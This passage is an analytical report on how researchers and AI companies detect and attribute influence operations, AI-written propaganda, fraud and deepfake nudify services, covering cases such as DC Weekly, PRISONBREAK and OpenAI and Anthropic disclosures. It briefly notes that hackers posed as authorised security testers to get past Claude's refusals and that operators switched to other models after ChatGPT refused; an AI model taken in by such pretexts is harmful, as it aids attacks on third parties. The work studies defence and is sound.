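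Smith and colleagues warn that people who are wrongly flagged can be censored. To reduce that risk, some labs accept missing more fakes. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a strict version of the method that first removes weak links and then drops accounts that don't closely resemble many others. This presumably makes small operations easier to miss.

### Why coordination isn't origin

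Even when the statistics correctly show that a group of accounts acted together, the accounts may be authentic. Many authentic users coordinate. Fans organise to promote a singer, activists agree to post at the same hour, and marketing agencies give paid influencers the same script. The traditional method assumes that authentic users act independently and so have limited similarities, as Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*.

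Pacheco and colleagues examined posts about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer rescue group, and found one tight cluster of accounts reposting messages supporting the group and another reposting messages against it. The similarity scores could not show whether governments, campaigners or angry individuals were behind either cluster. Silva and colleagues' null model has the same limitation. It doesn't account for topics or communities, so they concede that an improbable overlap may reflect shared interests.

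DFRLab also found it difficult to prove that another group of accounts belonged to the network of the Israeli firm STOIC, even though the accounts resembled STOIC's and at least twelve of them promoted a website that the firm had created.

### When every post has different wording

Language models can give every account its own version of a message, which removes the easiest clue, identical wording. Labs have responded by looking at traces that rewording doesn't change. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) compared accounts by whose posts they quickly shared and by the links and messages they had in common. They also compared the meaning of posts using sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and researchers can compare these lists with the same cosine formula.

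Testing these methods is hard because nobody has a complete list of the fake accounts in real data. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) avoids this problem by adding small groups of invented channels to a real dataset. The dataset contains 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. A language model wrote fictional rumours for the invented channels, along with ordinary posts as cover.

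The detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked when a campaign left that trace, but otherwise did little better than chance. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better, and picked out every campaign that posted its message often, including those that mixed Russian with English.

Quiet campaigns were harder to detect. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake. To catch 80% of the fakes in the hardest case, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to use a threshold that also flagged 16.6% of the genuine channels. It wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 29% of channels that relay open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small, so the percentages are rough. The errors were uneven because genuine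 channels that repeat the same sources look like a campaign.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram where AI wrote everything, and all the detectors failed. The simulated genuine channels were so alike that their typical coordination score was about 40 times that of real channels. If many more real people start writing their posts with AI, campaigns could become harder to detect for the same reason. However, these were synthetic campaigns on new channels, and real operators often use older accounts with a history that investigators can examine.

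Researchers might instead try to detect whether a machine wrote each post. In the same study, a simple classifier could usually tell simulated posts from real ones (AUC 0.96), even though Antonakaki and Ioannidis had given the model that wrote them examples of each real channel's posts to imitate. *When Detection Fails* (2025) considers a harder case, in which an attacker fine-tunes a model on human posts and never releases it for defenders to study. Even correct detection would reveal little about whether a post belongs to an abuse campaign, since many honest people use AI to write.

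### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly was a fake American news site that mixed ordinary stories with invented ones, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. One false story, that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, reached members of the US Congress. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site as part of a Russian operation in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) then used the site to study what happens when a real operation adopts generative AI.

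The researchers had downloaded almost every article before the site was exposed, when its operators had no reason yet to remove evidence. They analysed 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories from a few outlets nearly word for word. After that date, searches for the exact wording found nothing. They could still match many articles to their sources because both appeared on the same day with the same facts, quotations and, most usefully, pictures.

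The operators had also left some of the model's own notes in the articles. These included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated the text and descriptions of the slant the operators wanted, such as favouring Republicans or taking a cynical tone about NATO. These notes are strong evidence of AI use and of the site's political aims, but they don't identify the operators. The study relied on the earlier investigation for the link to Russia.

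After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during its busier period beforehand. In a survey of 880 American adults, ten articles about the war in Ukraine from after the switch were about as persuasive as ten from before it, and readers found the site equally credible. But output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed inside the operation at the same time.

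They also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics, based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is topic *i*'s share of an article. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But the researchers calculated entropy for each article before averaging, so the figure measures how many topics a typical article mixes. A site with one article devoted entirely to each of 28 topics would score zero. Their better evidence is that the operators, who had previously copied mainly from a few partisan outlets, started drawing on Fox News and Russian state media.

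### Two Six's findings on X

*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by Two Six Technologies, an American contractor that works for national-security customers, compares pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Their post volumes fell by half, while the number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The decline suggests that not all operators used AI as DC Weekly did, since that would have produced far more posts.

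The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages, up from two in 2024. They posted more slowly, and more of them went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would. Two Six thinks AI probably produced the images and translations. Most of the accounts still got almost no response.

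Two Six used human experts and machine-learning models to find the accounts. It counted an account as fake if it shared pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content without being openly linked to a government, and either behaved like a bot or misrepresented who ran it. The company reports an average precision of 86% and recall of 83%, which means that about one in seven flagged accounts was a mistake and the models missed about one in six fake accounts. It does not attribute the accounts to either government.

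The definition limits what the trend can show. Two Six excluded throwaway accounts and "deep cover" accounts that post only about another country's politics, and AI agents might be most useful for these two kinds of account. If some accounts became so humanlike that the models misclassified them, they would also disappear from the count, and operators would appear to be showing restraint. The company has a commercial interest in the subject and offers the full report and methodology only on request. Its finding that persistent, openly partisan accounts changed their habits is plausible, but it is weak evidence that operators in general are not using AI to post more.

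### PRISONBREAK and its rival explanations

In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, a Citizen Lab report, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) went further than most academic work by trying to link a cluster of accounts to a government. They studied a network on X that they called PRISONBREAK, whose users posed as Iranians and urged people to overthrow the Iranian government.

A Clemson team had found the first 37 accounts, which were active at the same hours and posted identical strings of hashtags. The Citizen Lab expanded the set to 53. About half had registered with the same obscure email domain, which X partly hides. All but one had opened in 2023, according to the published list, but the network made about 99.5% of its posts after the start of 2025. Activity followed a Middle Eastern working day, and at least 75% of posts came from X's website, although most people use the phone app.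 Fittarelli and colleagues had "high confidence" that the accounts were coordinated and fake. That seems right, because many different kinds of evidence support it.

The case that the PRISONBREAK network had a sponsor depends mostly on the timing of its posts on 23 June 2025. That day, during a twelve-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, which holds many political prisoners. Human Rights Watch put the strikes between 11:17 and 12:18. At 12:05 one of the network's accounts posted an AI-generated video of the supposed explosion at the prison gate, and several news outlets republished it as real. The first apparently genuine video the researchers found on X appeared a minute later. By 12:36 the network was telling people in Tehran to go and free the prisoners.

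Fittarelli and colleagues compared three explanations using a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists each piece of evidence and marks whether it fits each explanation, which makes it harder to collect only the facts that support a favourite. Citizen Lab's table has ten pieces of evidence, with these totals:

| Who ran PRISONBREAK? | Fits | Could go either way | Conflicts |
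|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli government | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| US government | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Another government | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The totals overstate the independent evidence. Fluent Persian and skilled use of AI fit all three explanations, so they don't help choose between them. "Prior knowledge" of Israeli strikes and posts "synchronized" with those strikes count as two items, but the researchers inferred the knowledge largely from the timing. The totals also count the Israeli foreign minister's repost of the fake video an hour later, which is weaker evidence because news organisations fell for the video too.

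The crucial claim is that the video's makers knew about the strikes in advance. The video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and a practised team with a video generator might have made it in that time. Fittarelli and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it more likely that the video was prepared beforehand. The table also has no column for a private group, such as Iranian exiles acting on their own. If such a group made the video, the natural explanation would be that it worked quickly.

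The researchers also found an account with an AI-generated reporter that promoted friendship between Israelis and Iranians. Of 83 accounts that had reshared one of its posts, 70 appeared to be selling engagement, and all 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK. The Citizen Lab had only medium confidence in a link between the account and PRISONBREAK, which was sensible because unrelated customers can buy engagement from the same seller.

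Fittarelli and colleagues concluded that an Israeli agency or a closely supervised contractor most likely operated the network, but they could not attribute it conclusively. They rated Israeli involvement "high" and American involvement "medium-high", which is confusing because two competing explanations can't both be more likely than not. Their evidence makes Israel the leading suspect but does not identify a specific agency or company.

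### Getting the data

The Citizen Lab partly blamed X for the gap, because outsiders cannot see the profile records that might confirm who ran the accounts. It sent X a list of the accounts on 30 September 2025 and had received no reply when it published two weeks later. Even the large-scale analysis of posts depended on Clemson's access to X data through an authorised third party.

This access used to be much easier to get. Twitter (now X) withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking public posts, in 2024, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Labs that want X's data in bulk now have to pay for it or find a partner who does.

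The European Union has tried to restore access by law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under one of its two routes, researchers apply directly to the company for public data. According to the European Commission (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need to study "systemic risks", which include threats to elections.

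A regulator must vet researchers before they can get private data. Researchers must belong to an academic institution, inside or outside the EU, and apply separately for each platform. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland, makes the final decision. This process might have given the Citizen Lab the records it lacked.

The EU's Digital Services Act process for giving vetted researchers access to platform data has not worked for anyone yet. The application portal opened on 28 October 2025. One team applied for TikTok data that day and was rejected on 19 February 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The application failed on five of seven points, even though two team members had taken part in a pilot of the process. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission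 holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still not approved any by September, according to Bruns's notes on a conference talk that month, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

An operation may last only a few weeks, so it could be over long before a lab receives a refusal that takes four months. It is also unclear whether regulators would let a lab use private account records to identify an operator, since the law grants access for studying risks. The Commission has enforced access to public data more strictly, and fined X in its first non-compliance decision under the Act.

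In August 2026 the EU classed ChatGPT as a search engine and added it to the services under its strictest rules (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). As a result, academics can now apply for data from an AI company as well as from social networks. Until a regulator approves such a request, outsiders will mostly have to rely on what OpenAI chooses to publish about its users' prompts.

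## What AI companies can see in their own logs

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic start with a user's prompts and must find out how the resulting text was used. Journalists work in the other direction, as FakeReporter did when it started with posts and looked for the people behind them. Anthropic explains that it may see an operation while its operators are still planning and choosing targets. Once the campaign is running, Anthropic depends on public sources and information from other companies.

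### From an alert to a ban

An investigation usually begins with a tip from outside or an alert from a classifier, a program trained to flag suspicious use. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through its own detection and investigations. The other two came from tips, one from the project All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI. Companies often tip one another off. WhatsApp, for example, supplied the lead for the case in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

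A single alert proves little because the same request can be innocent or abusive depending on its context. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls into this grey zone, which includes requests to translate a text, modify code or build a website. Marketing and propaganda can also look the same. One Kenyan user ordered political posts from Claude in batches of exactly 50 and used the same template, word for word, to promote shops.

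Investigators therefore look at the rest of the account, including earlier prompts, uploaded documents, registration details and the hours when the user was active. Then they look for other accounts controlled by the same person or group. A user in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news favouring the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. But the user always requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts through a program called "fake_news_3.py", and that pattern is easy to recognise in a new account.

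Accounts can also share instructions without sharing anything technical. Anthropic linked a group of users to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement. Their accounts shared no infrastructure and the users showed no visible signs of coordination, but all their workspaces followed the same playbook. At least four of the users worked for media outlets belonging to the movement's political wing.

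Next, investigators search the open web for text that the model produced. They ban the accounts, share what they have learned with partners and sometimes with the authorities, and decide whether to publish their findings. Banned operators may return. After several companies disrupted a Russian operation called Stop News, OpenAI found the people behind it apparently trying to resume it, this time asking for far fewer images.

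### The evidence in an account

Users tell chatbots a lot about themselves, because a model gives more useful answers when it knows their job and purpose. These statements are good evidence when they are incidental to the task, but nearly worthless when the user had something to gain by making them. OpenAI found workers in a Cambodian romance scam who asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer", which nobody would write to mislead an investigator. But users do lie to a model when a lie will get them past a refusal. The hackers in Anthropic's November 2025 espionage case pretended to be authorised testers of computer defences, according to Murray (2025) in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*.

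Technical data, such as the user's connection, phone number and working hours, is harder to fake for months than a sentence in a prompt. But it mostly indicates a location, and it can implicate the wrong person. During their break-ins, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters hacking group stole several API keys, which are codes that let a customer's software use a model. Anthropic reports that they used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key belonged to one of their victims, so an investigator who checked only its ownership would have blamed that victim for the attacks.

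The most persuasive evidence is text that a user generated and someone later posted. The log records when the model wrote the text, so investigators can rule out that the user pasted in something already public. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a campaign to defend a Russian man arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. A Russian-speaking user edited an article with ChatGPT on 26 October 2025, and it appeared online under a Spanish-speaking journalist's name the next day.

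Companies can still match an article to their logs after someone has lightly edited it. OpenAI found another article from that campaign that was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but somebody had removed the em dashes, which many readers treat as a sign of AI. In a different case, the same precaution left a garbled sentence on a Ghanaian news site.

### "Cyber special operations"

The same OpenAI report describes an account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. As far as OpenAI could tell, the account produced none of the propaganda that the company's investigators later found. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to polish periodic status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against foreign adversaries and against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

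In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT for help with a six-part plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and has since become prime minister. One part was to send Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents about her stance on immigration, and another was to accuse her of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. It included every part of the plan except the one about Inner Mongolia.

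According to the status report, the operators had launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found small numbers of posts on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, starting in late October. Many of the accounts were also created in late October. The posts carried memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and about American tariffs, both of which were in the plan. In November, accounts posted the same memes under a slightly different hashtag that expressed the same meaning in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel used both hashtags on copies of the same video, so the operators had probably corrected their own wording.

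This link is strong because the user had set out the campaign's themes in ChatGPT about two weeks before the hashtag appeared, so they are unlikely to have merely noticed it online. The phrase was also rare, and awkward enough in Japanese that strangers were unlikely to coin it independently. One of the X accounts that used it had not posted since January, when it posted nine replies, some of them insulting, to a tweet by the Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. The user's prompts also described harassing Li.

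The user also wrote in the prompts that the teams had published personal information about more than 20 dissidents on a website they described as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". Those exact words form the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in May 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. In August 2023, Meta had attributed Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Meta's attribution supports OpenAI's description of the user, and it would have relied on records that OpenAI doesn't hold. But OpenAI says little about how it connected the user to the police, so readers largely have to trust that connection.

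Some other matches are weaker. One prompt described spreading a false report that a dissident had died, with a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America had covered such a rumour in 2023, so the user could have known about it without taking part. OpenAI found an X account posing as the dissident's funeral committee but declined to attribute the account to a specific operation.

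OpenAI could not test the user's largest claims, which included 300 operators in one province, staff who posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, and forged US county court papers. People reporting to a superior have good reason to make their work sound impressive, which makes their admissions of failure more believable. By the user's count, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of the posts, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. The user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days. These admissions are consistent with what OpenAI found on YouTube, where none of the campaign's videos had more than four views.

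### Seven tweets from one prompt

In "Fish Food", another case from February 2026, OpenAI could trace generated text to where it was posted. The users in this case mostly wrote in Russian and generated material for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Some of this material appeared under Rybar's name. But the main user also once asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, posted by six different accounts that declared no connection to Rybar.

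Accounts often copy one another's posts, but these six had posted different texts that came from the same prompt. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation. Somebody must have passed the batch of texts around or controlled several of the accounts.

OpenAI could not confirm whether one operator ran all six accounts. The accounts seem to have also posted material that its models had not written, so some of their owners may have been running them independently and taking occasional instructions or payments. An investigator can therefore say with confidence only that the six tweets had one source.

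The most popular of the six tweets had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. The sample is tiny, but the wording of the tweets is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The same user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer unnamed clients, and to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious of the African projects had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Like GoLaxy's documents, these may be only a sales pitch, and OpenAI found no matching activity on the ground.

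### Reports to the boss

Like the Chinese user, others have put office paperwork through a chatbot. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT to write performance reviews for their bosses. This helps investigators because a report to a superior has to explain who did what, which propaganda posts are designed to conceal.

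Paperwork also exposed "Dark Clark", the Russian group behind a fake think tank called the Social Research Center, as described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create the campaign's content. A company that searched only for propaganda would have found little. The updates provided information about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

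Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The Russians seem to have controlled it through an invented leader called Mia Clark. They used ChatGPT to make some fakes, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of these circulated online.

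Johnson describes the public reaction to the group's recordings. One clip imitated the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. Another, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, featured a supposed employee of the state water company who claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. Such denials are useful outside evidence because officials were responding to the recording itself, months before OpenAI published anything. They show that a fake spread widely enough to worry someone, but readers depend on OpenAI for the claim that this group made it.

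OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the first time it had given that rating to an operation it disrupted. The scale, published by the Brookings Institution, measures how far an operation's material has spread, from one (a single community on a single platform) to six. The rating doesn't reflect confidence about who ran the operation, and OpenAI was much less sure of its sponsor than of its reach.

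The users had asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. OpenAI rightly treated this as only a possible connection, since people look up their rivals as well as their employers. Anthropic judged its user in the Central African Republic to be Politology's local media coordinator. It had better grounds for this firmer conclusion because it also had All Eyes on Wagner's independent findings.

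### Users who named their employers

Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, so three Iranian users registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs. But they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what they did there. They were planning what they called "cognitive warfare", a non-military programme to shape public opinion in Iran and abroad.

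Anthropic linked one operation to the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of Iran's Ministry of Culture and Islamic Guidance. It linked another to the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran a command room out of a seminary in Mashhad. The third belonged to the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

The conversations alone would not prove this, because a contractor might exaggerate its official standing. Documents with the institutions' branding in the footer are some further evidence, though a contractor would also put its client's name there. Anthropic allows for the possibility that the users were contractors by saying that each worked "within or on behalf of" the institution. The strongest evidence comes from public sources, which are independent of the users' chats and confirmed the positions of the people running the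 Mashhad command room and of a director-level official at Bina.

Anthropic's case against officials of the United Arab Emirates is harder to judge. A single user ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. In hundreds of sessions, a master file gave Claude the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation for a front group. The user also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with restrictions meant to keep any mention of the UAE out of both speeches.

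Anthropic linked all this to UAE government officials with high confidence, and described the case as "UAE-directed" in its heading. The master file named senior officials as the intended recipients, and several documents were ready for delivery to them. But a consultant hoping for a contract might address a dossier to a minister who never asked for it. Evidence that the officials paid for or ordered the work would rule this out, but Anthropic describes none. It could not confirm that any dossier or testimony reached its intended audience.

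A government client is still the most likely explanation, because the user was paying for the network of accounts and hundreds of sessions are a lot of work for a sales pitch. Anthropic may well have better unpublished evidence. The evidence it published explains why it suspected the UAE, but not why its confidence was high.

### What the logs miss

When ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, the operators went ahead without it. The user's reports claimed that teams in the province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the models' developers would have no logs of it. OpenAI knew about the campaign only because the user asked ChatGPT for help wording a report, and would have had no record of that report if the user had edited it with Qwen instead.

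AI companies' logs give them a skewed picture of abuse. Their cases come from people who chose a closed American model, often from a country where they had to evade a block to use it, and who then typed something revealing. Operators who run everything on their own machines, like those behind the agents that The New York Times investigated in September 2026, don't appear in these logs. Nobody knows how large the missing share is, so a drop in the cases companies report could mean less abuse or a move to other models.

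Some operators divide the work among several companies' models, so each company has only part of the record. The user in OpenAI's "No Bell" case, who wrote pro-Russian articles about Africa, asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini. The Bangladeshi program had Claude write image prompts too. Claude could not generate images, so Anthropic thinks the prompts went to other companies' models.

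An operator may not know which model they are using. Anthropic found criminals who set up fake resellers offering cheap access to Claude and secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. A propagandist who bought access from one of them would leave no trace in Anthropic's logs, but might mistakenly tell their boss that Claude had written everything.

Companies' logs also don't show what happens to text after it leaves the model. In a case involving Russian state media, Anthropic found one Claude-written post word for word on Sputnik Africa's X account and another on Telegram with about 2,000 views. It could not determine how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed figures in the millions for one official's account, but they came from the operator's own software, and Anthropic could not verify them.

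### Can outsiders check?

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. It had "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The report contained no indicators, which in a hacking case are typically the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers. As Murray explains, an organisation that finds published indicators in its own records can infer that the same campaign hit it too. Without them, other possible victims could not check whether they had been hit.

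Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that "there's nothing in the report" that defenders could act on, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. A line-by-line critique on the blog mbgsec also faulted it for lacking code or network captures. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the AI scientist Yann LeCun alleges a commercial motive, accusing Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

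Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He also gave some of the reasons for blaming China. The hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and their targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently did not work on one Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

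Activity during office hours is weak evidence that a state was involved, because private contractors keep the same hours. The overlap in infrastructure is much better evidence, and other researchers could have tested it if Anthropic had published the addresses. Leaving out these indicators weakened the public case for the attribution and left defenders without help. The omission does little to support LeCun's charge, though, since a company that wanted to frighten regulators would have gained from a report that others could confirm. In September 2026 Anthropic described the same campaign as the work of a "suspected" state-sponsored group, without explaining whether it had become less sure or had just chosen its words loosely.

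Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised another objection, based on the hackers' behaviour. She asked why a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American service when it could build something in-house, and concluded that it wanted to be seen. She may be right, but convenience may be enough to explain the choice. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's 2026 cases also used ChatGPT when they could have used Chinese models, and they hid behind VPNs.

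Anthropic's September 2026 report gave outsiders more to work with, although some of its indicators are far more useful than others:

| Case | What Anthropic published | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, November 2025 | No indicators | Ask a company that received them privately |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | Indicators of compromise and names of the malware | Search their own networks; compare one method with a Microsoft report from July 2026 |
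| French agency's fake news sites | A sample of domains with their matching X accounts, and the identifier of the shared deployment | Examine the sites and test whether they belong together |
| Malaysian election platform | Domains, server addresses, code repositories and fake accounts | Repeat the searches and look for related sites |
| Iranian institutions | Names of institutions and channels, project codes and codenames | Watch the channels; the codes mean little without the internal documents |
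| Bangladeshi fake news | The names of scripts and the format of the output | Very little |

Even the best of these indicators cover only the public part of a case. An outsider can use a list of domains to confirm that a network of fake news sites exists and that somebody set the sites up together, but not that Claude wrote the articles or that the account's user worked for a particular agency. Those claims depend on prompts and account records that only the company can read, and publishing them would raise privacy problems.

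Public evidence sometimes overlaps with a company's private evidence. OpenAI judged that users in the Argentine campaign were very likely in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. Facebook's public labels listed the same countries as the locations of the people managing four of the campaign's pages. In another case, Anthropic banned a user who was building a surveillance platform for, or as part of, a company called S2T. The platform's functions closely matched those of a product in a leaked S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described three years earlier.

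Other checks are narrower. France's Viginum agreed with OpenAI that the use of AI images in Stop News had fallen sharply. The "No Bell" articles often carried the byline of a scholar who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. Anyone can search Norway's national research register and see that the name isn't there. In another OpenAI case, a supposed institute listed at least three experts who had never heard of it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

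These checks support the companies' accounts, which is a reason to take their other findings seriously. But outsiders can run them only when a company has published enough detail. They help little in cases like the UAE one, where the most important claim depends on a file that nobody else has seen.

### When the company is the target

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the subject of its June 2026 report. It needs data centres, and the report attributed posts against data centres to people in China. The report also covered accounts that accused ChatGPT of exposing users' data. OpenAI called these accusations "entirely false", which may well be right, but readers can't verify it from the report. A company in this position might be tempted to make its ordinary critics look like foreign agents.

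Parts of OpenAI's account count against this suspicion. OpenAI called the debate over AI policy legitimate and said that the operators were exploiting concerns people already had. It also rated the activity Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, whereas the three influence operations it had rated in February were in Categories Three and Four.

OpenAI was also cautious about one of the two groups of users. These users wrote in vocabulary typical of China's public security system, and one called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood platforms with coordinated comments. But OpenAI said it could not establish which institution they worked for.

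OpenAI's evidence is weakest for the accounts that accused ChatGPT of leaking data, the case in which the company has the most direct interest. It linked these accounts to the Chinese network only through their public behaviour. Outsiders could in principle check that behaviour, but OpenAI notes that X appears to have suspended the accounts independently. The suspensions support the view that the accounts were fake, but they also leave other researchers with little more than screenshots.

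The campaign may have deserved its own report despite its low impact rating. OpenAI argued that it mattered for what it revealed about Chinese operators' intentions, and compared it to fake accounts that attacked Western rare-earth companies in 2022, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant had identified. The comparison is reasonable and draws on findings from outside OpenAI. But OpenAI chooses which of its cases to publish, and readers can't know how many it left out that were equally obscure but concerned subjects less important to its business.

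## How fraud and sexual deepfake services are traced

Unlike people who post propaganda, who need nothing back from their readers, scammers have to get money from their victims, and people who sell fake nudes have to find customers, take payments and provide support. These activities leave records with other businesses, such as payment companies, advertising platforms and app stores. Outsiders can therefore often find where victims and customers send money, but identifying who collects it is much harder.

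### Payment accounts

Clothoff is a "nudify" service, which uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Bellingcat, a nonprofit that specialises in open-source investigation, connects it to three similar services in *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024): Undress, Nudify and DrawNudes.

Most payment companies ban sales of this kind, so the operators disguised them. Clothoff's salespeople, known as dealers and available in chat around the clock, told customers to buy a particular video game key from a seller on G2A, a large games marketplace. The dealers then credited the customers with "coins" to spend on fake nudes. G2A's records would have shown the sale of a game. On another marketplace, a seller called AIPhoto offered a "VIP Member" package and made about 200 sales in one week.

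Bellingcat's researchers found these accounts by selecting each payment option and noting where it led. When a page didn't name its payment processor, they identified it with the developer tools in an ordinary web browser. The operators offered more than a dozen payment methods, which varied by the customer's country and changed from week to week, so an investigator who visited once would have missed most of them.

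The name on a payment account is a good lead, but it may belong to someone who only lends or rents out the account. Clothoff's dealers sometimes sent customers to a private individual's PayPal account. That person was probably involved in collecting the money, but may not have run the service or known what the customers were buying.

Smaller services can be more careless. Bellingcat's *AnyDream* (2023) examines an AI image platform that took Stripe payments through a third-party site and used a personal email address for PayPal. When a user asked the platform's customer support on Discord, a chat service, how to put a particular girl's face into pictures, a moderator gave detailed guidance. AnyDream told Bellingcat that its main customers were creators making images of themselves, and that it would soon limit deepfakes to users who had verified their identities. The moderator's reply strongly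 suggests that staff knew some customers were making images of other people.

### Following cryptocurrency

Anyone can read Bitcoin's ledger of payments, but it identifies payers and recipients only by addresses, and one person can create as many addresses as they like. Analysts therefore try to work out which addresses have the same owner. Their basic tool is the common-input rule. If a single transaction spends coins from several addresses, analysts assume that one owner controls them all, because the transaction needs a valid signature for each.

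Suppose a scam victim paid into address A, and the ledger also contains these transactions:

| Transaction | Addresses that pay | What the rule infers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A and B have the same owner |
| 2 | B and C | C belongs to that owner too |
| 3 | C, M and N | M and N also belong to that owner |

The analyst now has five addresses, up from the one the victim knew about. If coins move from any of them to an exchange that checks customers' identities, the exchange should have a name on file, which police can demand but journalists usually can't.

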